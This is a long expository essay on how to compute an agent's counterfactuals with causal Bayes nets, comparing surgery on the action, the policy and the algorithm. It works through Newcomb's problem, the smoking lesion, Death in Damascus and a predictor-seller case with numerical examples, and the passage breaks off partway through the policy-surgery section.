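# Intervening on the Action, the Policy or the Algorithm: Three Ways to Compute an Agent's Counterfactuals with Causal Bayes Nets

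## Causal Bayes nets, surgery and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options. Most versions tell the agent to estimate how good the result of each option would be and to take the one with the best estimate. The agent therefore needs a way to work out what would happen under each option, including those it will reject. Causal Bayes nets, a formalism developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, offer one way. The modeller represents the world as variables joined by arrows of cause and effect, sets the value of one variable, and computes what follows. But the modeller must first decide whether the variable that stands for the agent's choice is the physical action, the internal make-up (the policy) that produces the action, or the output of the algorithm that the agent runs. This decision rarely matters in everyday problems, but it matters a great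 deal when someone else can predict or copy the agent.

This threefold division comes from Anna Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, the third in a series of posts on the forum Less Wrong. She asks what people, and other agents built roughly like them, are calculating when they imagine what "would" happen "if" they took actions they won't take. She means any agent that lists the actions it could take, estimates the value of what would follow from each, and takes the one with the highest estimate. This is puzzling because such an agent is itself a physical system. If it is deterministic and is going to turn left, a world with the same past in which it turns right is impossible, yet the agent has to put a value on that world before it can reject turning right.

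Some of Salamon's readers denied that there was a puzzle. One argued that an agent that is still deliberating does not know what it will do, so every option is possible as far as it can tell and none contradicts a fact it knows. Another replied that this sort of possibility is only ignorance, and that all options but one are impossible whether or not the agent knows which one is possible. The practical difficulty remains, because not knowing what it will do does not help the agent decide what else to hold fixed when it supposes that it takes a particular option.

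The philosopher Nelson Goodman, whom Salamon quotes, illustrated this difficulty with a piece of butter that was eaten yesterday and never heated. Classical logic counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false. So it is true that if the butter had reached 150°F it would have melted, and also true that if it had reached 150°F it would not have melted. Nobody who uses such sentences means them that way. We want to keep the facts about how butter behaves and drop the fact that this piece stayed cold, so we need a rule for which facts to keep and which to drop.

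### Surgery on a net

A causal Bayes net contains such a rule. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, build up the definition from the plain Bayesian network, which is a graph of random variables joined by arrows, with no cycles. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. The probability of any complete state of the world is then a product with one factor for each variable, and each factor depends only on that variable's parents:

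Pr(V₁, …, Vₙ) = Pr(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × Pr(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

(Pr denotes probability here because P will soon be used for something else.) In a plain Bayesian network, an arrow may represent only an association. The network is causal if every arrow represents a direct causal influence, and the graph then also determines what happens when someone intervenes from outside to set a variable.

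Salamon's illustration is a beach. Her net has four variables: the season, the day of the week, whether it is sunny, and how many people go to the beach. The season influences the sun, and the sun and the day of the week influence the number of beach-goers. Nothing in the net influences the season or the day, so they simply have fixed probabilities. The product is:

Pr(season, day, sun, goers) = Pr(season) × Pr(day) × Pr(sun | season) × Pr(goers | sun, day)

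To evaluate the sentence "If last Wednesday had been sunny, there would have been more beach-goers," she starts with the net and its ordinary probabilities. She leaves the day at Wednesday, sets the sun variable to "sunny", and ignores the season because it is a parent of the sun variable. She keeps every other probability the same and computes the resulting distribution over beach-goers.

The middle step is surgery, or intervention, and Pearl's notation for it is do(sun = sunny). In the formula it deletes a single factor, the one that used to determine the sun:

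Pr(season, day, goers | do(sun = sunny)) = Pr(season) × Pr(day) × Pr(goers | sunny, day)

States of the world without sunshine get probability zero. This answers Goodman's problem, at least inside the model. Variables upstream of the one being set keep their old probabilities, and those downstream respond through their usual mechanisms. Salamon concedes in a footnote that she has skipped over how to get from an English sentence to a list of variables to set. Nobody would notice the omission in the beach example, but the whole dispute about an agent's own choices is over this step.

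Surgery differs from conditioning, which means updating on the news that a variable has some value. Salamon gives no numbers for the beach example, so suppose that half of all days fall in summer and half in winter, and that the sun shines on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days. Somebody who learns that a day was sunny should raise the probability that it was a summer day from 50% to 80%. If they instead imagine making the sun shine by surgery, they should leave the probability at 50%, because making the sun shine would not make it summer.

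This makes no difference to the expected crowd in the current net, because the season affects the beach only through the sun. It does make a difference if we add an arrow from the season straight to the beach-goers, to represent school holidays, for example. If a sunny Wednesday draws 1,000 people in summer and 100 in winter, conditioning on sunshine gives an expected crowd of 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 100 = 820, while surgery gives 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = 550. The difference of 270 arises because sunshine is evidence of summer, which also draws people through the new arrow, and not because of any effect of the sun.

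### Interventions and strict counterfactuals

One commenter on Salamon's post objected that her beach calculation yields an interventional distribution, not a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. An interventional distribution describes a single world after somebody has changed it. Pearl uses "counterfactual" only for questions that involve more than one world at once, the actual world and the world as it would have been.

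The commenter uses a headache as an example. The answer to "I am about to take an aspirin. Will my headache go away?" depends on Pr(headache | do(aspirin)), an interventional quantity. "I took an aspirin an hour ago and my headache is gone. Would I still have it if I hadn't?" is a strict counterfactual, because the speaker supposes something that conflicts with what they have observed but still wants to use those observations. That the headache went away is some evidence about what sort of headache it was. Pearl's procedure for such questions therefore starts with an extra step, in which one updates one's beliefs about the background causes on everything that actually happened. One then performs the surgery and computes forward.

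By this standard the beach sentence is a strict counterfactual, since it concerns a particular Wednesday that was not sunny. Clouds are evidence of winter, and on the numbers above they lower the probability of summer to 20%, so a sunny version of that Wednesday would have drawn 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 100 = 280 people. The same net with the same probabilities gives 820, 550 or 280, depending on whether we learn that a day was sunny, make an arbitrary day sunny, or ask how many people would have come if a day we know was cloudy had been sunny.

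The correction is fair, but it barely weakens Salamon's argument. An agent that is still deciding has not acted yet, so supposing that it takes a particular option doesn't contradict any record of what it did. It needs the interventional quantity for each option, and "counterfactual" in discussions like hers is usually a loose word for that.

### Newcomb's problem

The choice of variable becomes urgent in a problem devised by the physicist William Newcomb. The philosopher Robert Nozick first wrote about it in print, and he restated it in Martin Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. The agent may take both ("two-boxing") or only the second ("one-boxing"). The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the agent would one-box, and nothing if it predicted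 that the agent would two-box. The being makes its prediction and then fills the second box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses, and the agent knows all of this.

Write A for the agent's action, P for the prediction and U for the payoff, which is:

| | P = one box | P = both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| A = one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A = both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick says only that the being is almost certainly right. MacDermott and colleagues make it right 99% of the time, which they read as two conditional probabilities: 99% that the million is there given that the agent one-boxes, and 99% that the million isn't there given that the agent two-boxes.

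Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by conditioning on them. In the form that Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, gives, the value of an action a is the sum, over the possible states s of the world, of Pr(s | a) times the value of doing a in s. Here the states are the two predictions:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

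So conditioning favours one-boxing by a wide margin, and it would still do so with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor is right with probability q, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000 × q + $1,001,000 × (1 − q). The two are equal at q = 0.5005, as many of Gardner's readers worked out. The predictor therefore only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss, provided the agent values each dollar equally.

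Nozick calls the opposing argument the dominance argument. The million is already in the box or it is not, and in either column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. He thought both arguments were powerful and that the job was to explain what is wrong with one of them. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The other 22 proposed ways of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible.

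The obvious reply to the dominance argument is that it assumes the state of the box is independent of the choice, which is false here. Nozick considered this reply in his original paper but gave it up because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and any child of S will die of it too. The gene also inclines people towards scholarly life. The man would somewhat prefer to be an academic, but he reasons that he probably has the gene if he chooses academia and probably doesn't if he chooses professional baseball. So he takes up baseball to avoid dying of the disease. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the man's choice is evidence about who his father was but has no influence on it.

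This example has the same graph as the beach example with the school holidays. The gene replaces the season, the career replaces the sun, and the early death replaces the crowd. Surgery on the career does not change the probability of the gene, so the man can go to graduate school.

A causal net for Newcomb's problem looks much the same. MacDermott and colleagues point out that changing the prediction would not change the agent's action, so there is no causal arrow from P to A. There is no arrow from A to P either, because the action comes after the prediction. To explain the correlation with causal arrows alone, they add a common cause, the agent's predisposition to take one box or two, which influences both A and P. A and P in turn influence U. Conditioning on A gives information about the predisposition, and therefore about P, which is why one-boxing appears to be worth $990,000.

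Nozick warned against concluding too quickly that the one-boxer is making the ballplayer's mistake, since whatever makes the easy case easy may also be a reason to decide the hard case differently. One candidate for such a reason is that the predisposition in Newcomb's problem plausibly includes the reasoning about the boxes that the agent is using to decide. The man's gene, by contrast, will kill him or spare him however well he reasons about careers. Pearl's rules apply equally well whether we treat the predisposition as a fixed background fact, like the gene, or as part of what the agent is choosing. The choice between these treatments is a choice of where to intervene on the graph.

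### Three candidates for the choice

Salamon sets out three answers. In each, the agent uses surgery to set one variable to every possible value in turn, computes the expected payoff for that value, and acts on the one with the highest.

Action surgery sets the act, A. The graph has arrows from A to U and from P to U, with nothing joining A and P.

Policy surgery sets Π (capital pi), the agent's "innards", by which Salamon means the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. An arrow runs from Π to A, and another runs from Π to P because the being has scanned the agent's brain. Arrows also run from A and P to U.

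Algorithm surgery sets L, the output of the abstract computation that the agent is one instance of. The idea comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Arrows run from L to A and P, and from A and P to U. Another arrow runs from L to the decision of any similar agent that runs the same computation.

On her account the agent that operates on A takes both boxes, and the agents that operate on Π and on L take one.

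For Newcomb's problem alone, the graphs for Π and L have the same shape, but Π is a piece of matter in a particular place whose arrows are ordinary physical effects, while L has no location and has effects wherever the computation runs. An agent cannot tell from the predictor's track record which graph to use. Observed correlations and the results of interventions do narrow down the causal models that fit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains, but 99% accuracy fits a common cause in the brain and one in the computation equally well.

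One reader asked Salamon why all her agents operate on variables that have no parents, when the sun in the beach example had one. She answered that one could draw the parents in, but the decision procedure would ignore them because surgery removes those arrows. It follows, as she explains, that once an agent has taken its information into account, it must treat the variable it sets as uncorrelated with everything except that variable's effects. An agent that operates on A must regard its act as uncorrelated with the being's prediction, however good the being's record. An agent that operates on Π must regard its circuitry as uncorrelated with that of another agent that merely resembles it, and an agent that operates on L must regard its algorithm as uncorrelated with any algorithm that its graph does not place downstream of L.

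The same reader then asked what a graph with both the innards and the algorithm would look like. The suggested graph was a chain, L → Π → A. If the being makes its prediction by scanning Π, then P is a child of Π. Intervening on A then leaves P's probabilities unchanged, while intervening on Π or L lets P vary with the choice.

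## Intervening on the action

For an agent that intervenes on its action, the value of an act a is its expected payoff under surgery on A:

E[U | do(A = a)]

Intervening on the action is causal decision theory (CDT) in Pearl's notation. When other factors also affect the outcome, the agent averages over them using the probabilities it already had, as Barnett explains in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*.

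In Newcomb's problem, let p be the agent's probability that the second box is full. The prediction is not downstream of the act, so p is the same whichever act the agent supposes:

E[U | do(A = one box)] = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p

E[U | do(A = both boxes)] = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is, so the agent can choose without knowing p. Making the boxes transparent only sets p to 0 or 1, which leaves the $1,000 difference unchanged. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gets the same two values from an older version of CDT, which uses sentences of the form "if I were to do this, that would result" instead of graphs.

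The product formula shows why p stays put. Write C for the predisposition that influences both the act and the prediction. Before surgery, the three variables have the joint distribution:

Pr(C, A, P) = Pr(C) × Pr(A | C) × Pr(P | C)

Intervening on A deletes the middle factor. That factor was the only link between the act and the predisposition, so supposing an act does not change the probability of the prediction.

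Suppose that half of all agents are predisposed to one-box and half to two-box, that every agent acts on its predisposition, and that the predictor reads the predisposition correctly 99% of the time. Then p = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. Under surgery, the expected value is $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. Conditioning on the same net gives $990,000 and $11,000, as in the evidential calculation.

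MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would measure the surgical quantities. The experimenter finds agents similar enough to the one deciding, randomly assigns each of them an act, and records what they receive. The experimenter must be outside the system so that the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. Full boxes would then be equally common in both groups, and the two-boxers would receive $1,000 more on average. The predictor would also do no better than chance, which may be part of what critics dislike about the method.

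### The smoking lesion

The best case for cutting the arrow into the act comes from problems in which the act is correlated with a bad outcome but plainly doesn't cause it. Nozick's reluctant academic was one. The standard example is the smoking lesion, which comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with numbers, set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

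Suppose that in the past exactly the people with the lesion have smoked. An agent that conditions on its act then reasons as follows:

Refrain: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Smoke: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem because Yudkowsky and Soares derive this problem from it by renaming the variables. The agent refrains, so it gives up $1,000 and gains no protection.

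For surgery we also need the share of people with the lesion, say 20%. The probability of cancer is then 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.6%, whichever act we suppose. Refraining is worth 0.794 × $1,000,000 = $794,000 and smoking is worth $795,000, so the agent smokes.

Agents that use either of the two rival methods also smoke, so this result doesn't favor action surgery. In policy surgery, the lesion influences the act through the agent's circuitry, so the graph contains lesion → Π → A. Setting Π deletes the arrow from the lesion. The probability of cancer stays at 20.6%, because the cancer does not depend on any scan of Π, and smoking is again $1,000 ahead.

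Algorithm surgery gives the same result if the lesion works by changing the output L, and we replace Π with L. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a more careful graph, in which an agent without the lesion slightly dislikes smoking. The lesion therefore determines which of two algorithms controls the body, and the agent cannot tell which one it is running. Setting the output of the smoke-loving algorithm does not change the probability of the lesion. Smoking is better by $1,000 times that probability, or $200 on the figures above, because this algorithm controls the body only if the lesion is present.

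The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that a consistent agent must either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain. But an agent that cuts the arrows at Π or L one-boxes and smokes. The smoking lesion therefore supports cutting the arrows from background causes somewhere, but it doesn't show that they should be cut at A.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think the smoking lesion example is badly confused and recommend dropping it. Philosophers have a reply to it called the tickle defence. An agent that notices its own craving already has whatever evidence the craving gives about the lesion, so its act adds no further evidence, and even an evidential agent can smoke. The correlation would also vanish in a population of agents that all refrained.

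In a cleaner case, an agent may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it otherwise would have done, and it must then pay $1,000 for a check-up. If the agent believes that it nearly always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is strong evidence of a cosmic ray. An agent that conditions on its action therefore expects to lose about $900 by taking the $100, so it takes the $1, and its belief about itself stays true. Surgery on the action doesn't change the probability of a ray, so an agent that uses it takes the $100.

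### Impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares object that an agent using action surgery asks about worlds that cannot occur. They imagine a causal decision theorist walking away from an infallible predictor with $1,000. He says that if he had taken one box, he would have left with nothing. In the world he describes, the infallible predictor has mispredicted exactly the act he changed. They compare this to supposing that a working calculator displays the wrong sum while arithmetic stays the same.

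Barnett reports an answer from James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT. On Joyce's view, an agent who talks of intervening is supposing an act in order to isolate what it would bring about, not claiming that anyone actually breaks the causal order. Supposing an act is different from predicting what will happen, so the two-boxer does not expect the predictor to fail, just as an engineer who asks how a bridge would stand without one of its cables does not expect the cable to disappear.

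Yudkowsky and Soares can hardly reject this outright, because they describe their own agent's hypotheticals as tools for evaluating acts, not as beliefs. Their agent also supposes impossible things. If its algorithm in fact outputs "one box", then a world where the same algorithm outputs "both boxes" is as impossible as one where a theorem is false. So they can't object to surgery on A just because it produces an impossible world, and have to argue instead that A is the wrong thing to vary.

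The reply is harder to defend in two betting cases devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, because they need no predictor. Kment discusses a version of one in which the agent is certain that determinism is true. The agent can raise its arm or keep it down. Either act is a bet on the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws of nature, guaranteed that the arm would stay down.

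| | Arm had to stay down | Arm did not have to stay down |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

The proposition concerns the past and the laws, so intervening on the act does not change its probability, q. Raising the arm is worth $11q − $1 and keeping it down is worth $11q − $10, so raising it is worth $9 more whatever q is. Yet the agent is certain that it will lose $1 if it raises the arm, because then the arm did not have to stay down, and that it will win $1 if it keeps the arm down.

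Here the supposition leads the agent to prefer what it believes is a sure loss to what it believes is a sure gain. The agent acts on the supposition, so this is a problem even if nobody takes it for a forecast. Kment concludes that an agent should evaluate each option only on the assumption that the option is compatible with everything the decision does not causally affect. The agent should condition to the extent that it thinks those unaffected facts determine its act, and use CDT to the extent that it thinks they leave the act open. The overall value is an average of the two, weighted by how likely the agent finds each possibility. This keeps the cut where the past leaves the act open, but it gives up the general dominance argument and sometimes departs from CDT in Newcomb's problem.

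### Forecasting one's own winnings

Another complaint is that the agent mispredicts its winnings. With p at 0.5, it values two-boxing at $501,000, but when it two-boxes it almost always finds the second box empty.

But the error is in the p and not in the surgery. An agent that can follow the derivation above knows that it will take both boxes, and it knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time. It should therefore set p = 0.01:

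One box: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

The second figure equals both the average payout to two-boxers and the value that conditioning gives for two-boxing. The agent forecasts its winnings correctly and still prefers two-boxing by $1,000. Joyce (2012) argues more generally, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, that people misapply CDT when they have the agent choose before it has processed all the available information about what its acts would cause.

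The $10,000 is the two-boxer's estimate of what it would get if it left the $1,000 behind, given that the other box is very probably empty. As a forecast of what actual one-boxers win, the figure is far too low, since they average $990,000. Their record can't test the two-boxer's estimate, though, because most of them faced a full box.

Surgery also works better than conditioning when an agent is certain what it will do. If the probability of one-boxing is zero, conditioning on it is undefined, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent with such a belief does what it expected to do. The intervention do(A = one box) is still defined, because it replaces the mechanism that gave one-boxing zero probability.

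The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that nearly all one-boxers end up with a million and that most two-boxers leave with $1,000. He still thinks two-boxing is rational, because it guarantees $1,000 more than one-boxing would have. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a problem can be unfair in this way, for example if someone pays agents for following the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. They deny that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the predictor responds only to which act it expects, not to how the agent arrives at it. Since both sides agree about the payoffs, a better forecast won't settle the dispute. This is the reason to consider intervening on something the predictor does respond to.

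### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can be badly wrong about p and lose nothing, because two-boxing has the same $1,000 advantage whatever p is. In other problems, which act is better depends on p, and p depends on the agent's prediction of its own act.

Gibbard and Harper brought the best-known example into decision theory. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because their appointment was always in Aleppo. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly where the man will be. Survival is worth $1,000,000 and the journey costs $1,000.

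Let d be the man's probability that Death will be in Damascus. Then:

E[U | do(A = stay)] = (1 − d) × $1,000,000

E[U | do(A = flee)] = d × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Because Death predicts perfectly, d should equal the man's probability that he will stay, so whichever act he settles on, the other looks better. If he thinks he is 90% likely to stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so he decides to flee. Once he thinks he is only 10% likely to stay, staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing $99,000, so he changes his mind again.

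Joyce's reply rests on a principle he calls Full Information, quoted in *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*. An agent should act on its estimates of value only when the beliefs behind them include all the freely available evidence about what its acts would cause. The man's leanings are evidence of this kind, because he can predict from them where Death will be. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that deliberation can change direction even when the only new information is how it has gone so far. So the man shouldn't act on his first calculation. He shifts a little towards the act that looks better, revises d and calculates again, repeating this until he has no reason to shift further.

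The process stops where the two values are equal. Setting (1 − d) × $1,000,000 equal to d × $1,000,000 − $1,000 gives d = 0.5005. The man is then 50.05% likely to stay and 49.95% likely to flee. Each act is worth $499,500 by his calculation, so he is indifferent and may do either.

This does tell him when to stop deliberating, but it leaves him in an odd position, because he knows that he is certain to die and yet calculates as if he had an even chance of living. Yudkowsky and Soares draw two consequences. First, almost half the time he will spend $1,000 on a pointless journey, whereas an agent that sees that Death will be wherever it goes would stay at home. Second, he will refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin, one whose landing Death cannot predict, even though going where the coin sends him would give him a real 50% chance of survival. That chance is worth $500,000, less an average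 of $500 for the journey, which makes $499,500. He already assigns exactly that value to either act without the coin, so he won't pay the dollar.

The second consequence is much more serious, since the man gives up half a million dollars' worth of survival to save one dollar. In Ahmed's related case, *Dicing with Death*, the agent can pay for a randomiser. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* defends CDT against this case and criticises the case's two unusual features, Death's fantastic powers of prediction and the costly randomiser. An agent who will never meet such a predictor need not worry much about the example, but that doesn't help someone who wants a method for predictor problems.

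Some problems also have no harmless equilibrium. Schwarz imagines that Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister is watching and will kill the man at once if he ends up unsure what to do. He then seems to have good reason to settle on one city, even though the other will look better as soon as he has chosen. The equilibrium method allows only the undecided state, in which Death's sister kills him.

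### A seller who can predict the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, showed how a seller can use this instability to make money. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no way of randomising that she can't foresee.

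Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first box or the second, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy nothing. The first box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so the probability that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For the second box it is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to contain $3. By surgery on the act, buying that box is worth at least:

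0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

The buyer therefore buys. But whichever box he buys, the seller foresaw it with probability 0.75, so the real expectation is:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

He agrees with this second figure as soon as he has paid the dollar. He could have kept his money by buying nothing. This is an important difference from Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer can at least say that the predictor left him with worse options.

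Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier stage to make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. At that point the buyer treats his own Tuesday purchase like any other event, so he expects to lose $0.25 by it. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

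Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller needs hardly any skill at prediction, in reply to a defender of CDT who might say that nobody could predict him well enough. If she guesses the box correctly 51% of the time, she can put in $2.02 instead of $3. The buyer still values one of the boxes at $1.01 or more, and she pays out on average 0.49 × $2.02, or about $0.99, for each dollar she takes. People are this predictable at rock-paper-scissors, where one online program reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

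A fair coin helps the buyer less than it seems to. A causal decision theorist never strictly prefers to toss it, and tosses it only when he is indifferent between the boxes. If the seller can see him reach for the coin, she can threaten to empty both boxes when he does. Tossing then causes a loss, so he decides without the coin and she can again profit at his expense.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the calculation. Oesterheld and Conitzer use the buyer's probabilities from before he deliberated, whereas Schwarz requires a choice to be best by the buyer's probabilities at the moment of choosing. By that standard no purchase is rational, because once the buyer knows which box he'll take, the other is the one likely to be full. Buying nothing isn't rational either, since both boxes are then likely to be full. Schwarz advises the buyer to remain undecided. If the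 seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20.

If she can foresee it, she has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, but he could also understand the view that the norms of rationality don't prescribe anything here. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulated exactly this situation. The reply therefore keeps CDT from endorsing the losing purchase, but E[U | do(A = a)] then doesn't determine what a predictable agent should do.

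Other repairs change more of the theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest letting the buyer hold several probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty on some distribution, so the buyer keeps his money. He still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every distribution. They also consider a version of CDT in which the buyer follows on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. He then avoids the sure loss, but he still buys a box when there is only one sale.

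Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, responds to a closely related case, by the philosophers Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, that includes a safe option. He shows that CDT favours the risky option only if the agent is risk-neutral, so a risk-averse causal decision theorist can choose the safe one. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer is risk-neutral by stipulation, and few people would explain his trouble by saying that he should be more averse to risking a dollar.

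### Whether a choice is an intervention

All these calculations treat the agent's act as set from outside the net. In 1994, the philosophers Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed that causal and evidential decision theorists disagree only about whether the act is set this way. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* quotes them as saying that the two sides share their normative principles and differ about "the causal processes at work in the context of decision making". Both can condition on the act, but the causal decision theorist holds that a decision is an intervention, so the agent should condition on an act that comes about independently of its usual causes. Christopher Hitchcock extended the proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016).

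Intervening on the action is attractive because it turns a dispute about rationality into one about what happens when somebody chooses. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes intervening, very roughly, as making yourself act by means that none of the other factors in the graph cause. If a genuine choice is like that, the correlation between act and prediction in Newcomb's problem disappears and the agent should take both boxes, but if choices have ordinary causes, the correlation remains.

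Schwarz raised three difficulties for the proposal in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*. One is that interventions may not be available. Suppose that the agent's predisposition fully determines its act, and that the predictor errs 1% of the time only because it reads the predisposition imperfectly. Then nothing outside the graph influences the act, so no event counts as an intervention on it. A robot running a deterministic program is in this position but still has to make decisions.

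Even where interventions on the action are possible, they may be the wrong events to use for ranking the agent's options. For example, random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles might occasionally make it grab one box despite its predisposition. Such a twitch technically counts as an intervention because it breaks the correlation between predisposition and act. But the agent doesn't control its twitches, and it is hard to see why it should rank its options by what would follow from one.

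The last difficulty, from Stern, concerns an agent that is unsure which causal model is true. It assigns 50% probability to each of two hypotheses. Under the first, an intervention and a good outcome each have a 90% chance, and under the second, each has a 10% chance. The two events are independent under both hypotheses, and the agent is certain that intervening has no influence on the outcome. Yet learning that it has intervened raises its probability for the first hypothesis from 50% to 90%, and its probability for the good outcome from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. An agent that conditions on its interventions would treat this correlation as a reason to intervene, which is the mistake CDT is meant to prevent.

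Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, avoids it by borrowing a device from the philosopher David Lewis. The agent computes the value of an act separately under each causal hypothesis K and then averages, using the probabilities that the hypotheses had before it supposed any act:

Value of a = Σ Pr(K) × E[U | do(A = a), K]

The act can no longer count as evidence for one hypothesis over another. Schwarz responded that the "do" is now unnecessary. If one hypothesis is that the box is full and the other that it is empty, ordinary conditioning within each gives $1,000,000p for one box and $1,000,000p + $1,000 for both, without any surgery. He later reported, in *IDT again*, that Stern had convinced him in conversation that things are not so easy.

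Stern has also defended a demanding view of choice, on which an agent really chooses only if the existing chances neither compel the agent to take any option nor incline the agent towards one. Stern argues that interventionists can answer the challenges to their theory by placing restrictions of this sort on the chances of an agent's options. These restrictions would plausibly rule out the troublesome pair of hypotheses above, one of which gives the agent's own intervention a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance. But the view is little help with Schwarz's first example, because the robot's program settles what it will do and so the robot doesn't count as really choosing.

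Joyce reads surgery as supposition, which removes the need to find an actual intervention. An agent can suppose a different act without anything in their muscles breaking the causal order. But cutting the arrows into A then no longer follows from how choices come about. An agent who may suppose a different act while holding the policy fixed may equally suppose a different policy and let the act follow from it.

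## Intervening on the policy

An agent that intervenes on its policy values each policy π by its expected payoff under surgery on Π:

E[U | do(Π = π)]

In Newcomb's problem, the agent compares a policy of taking one box with a policy of taking both. Arrows run from Π to the act A and the prediction P, and from A and P to the payoff U. The joint distribution is the earlier one with Π in place of the predisposition:

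Pr(Π, A, P) = Pr(Π) × Pr(A | Π) × Pr(P | Π)

Action surgery deleted the middle factor. Policy surgery deletes Pr(Π) and keeps the rest. The policy still produces the act, and the being that has read the policy is still right 99% of the time:

E[U | do(Π = one box)] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

E[U | do(Π = both boxes)] = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The agent picks the one-boxing policy and takes one box. The dominance argument works only if the second box is equally likely to be full under both options, but here the probability is 0.99 under the one-boxing policy and 0.01 under the two-boxing policy.

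Intervening on the policy also settles the cases in which action surgery was unstable. If Death reads the man's policy perfectly, staying in Damascus is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1,000. A policy of paying $1 for an unpredictable coin and following the result is worth $499,499, so he buys the coin. The buyer whose seller is 75% accurate values a policy of buying either box at −$0.25 and a policy of buying nothing at $0, so he keeps his money. Neither man has to guess what he will do before calculating these values, because the prediction changes with the policy he considers.

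### Causes upstream of the policy

Conditioning on the act gives the same two figures. In this graph Π has no causes for the agent to learn about, so learning the policy has the same consequences as setting it. The policy determines the act, so learning the act is as informative as learning the policy.

The values come apart when something upstream of Π also affects the payoff by another route. Suppose that the being scans only one agent in ten. For the rest, it looks up which of two equally large schools the agent attended. At one school, 99% of the graduates have one-boxing policies, and at the other, 99% have two-boxing policies. Both methods are right 99% of the time, so conditioning still gives $990,000 and $11,000. But setting the policy doesn't change the school. For an agent that has forgotten which school it went to, the probability that the being predicts one-boxing is 0.1 × 0.99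 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.549 under the one-boxing policy and 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.451 under the other. So:

One box: 0.549 × $1,000,000 = $549,000

Both boxes: 0.451 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $452,000
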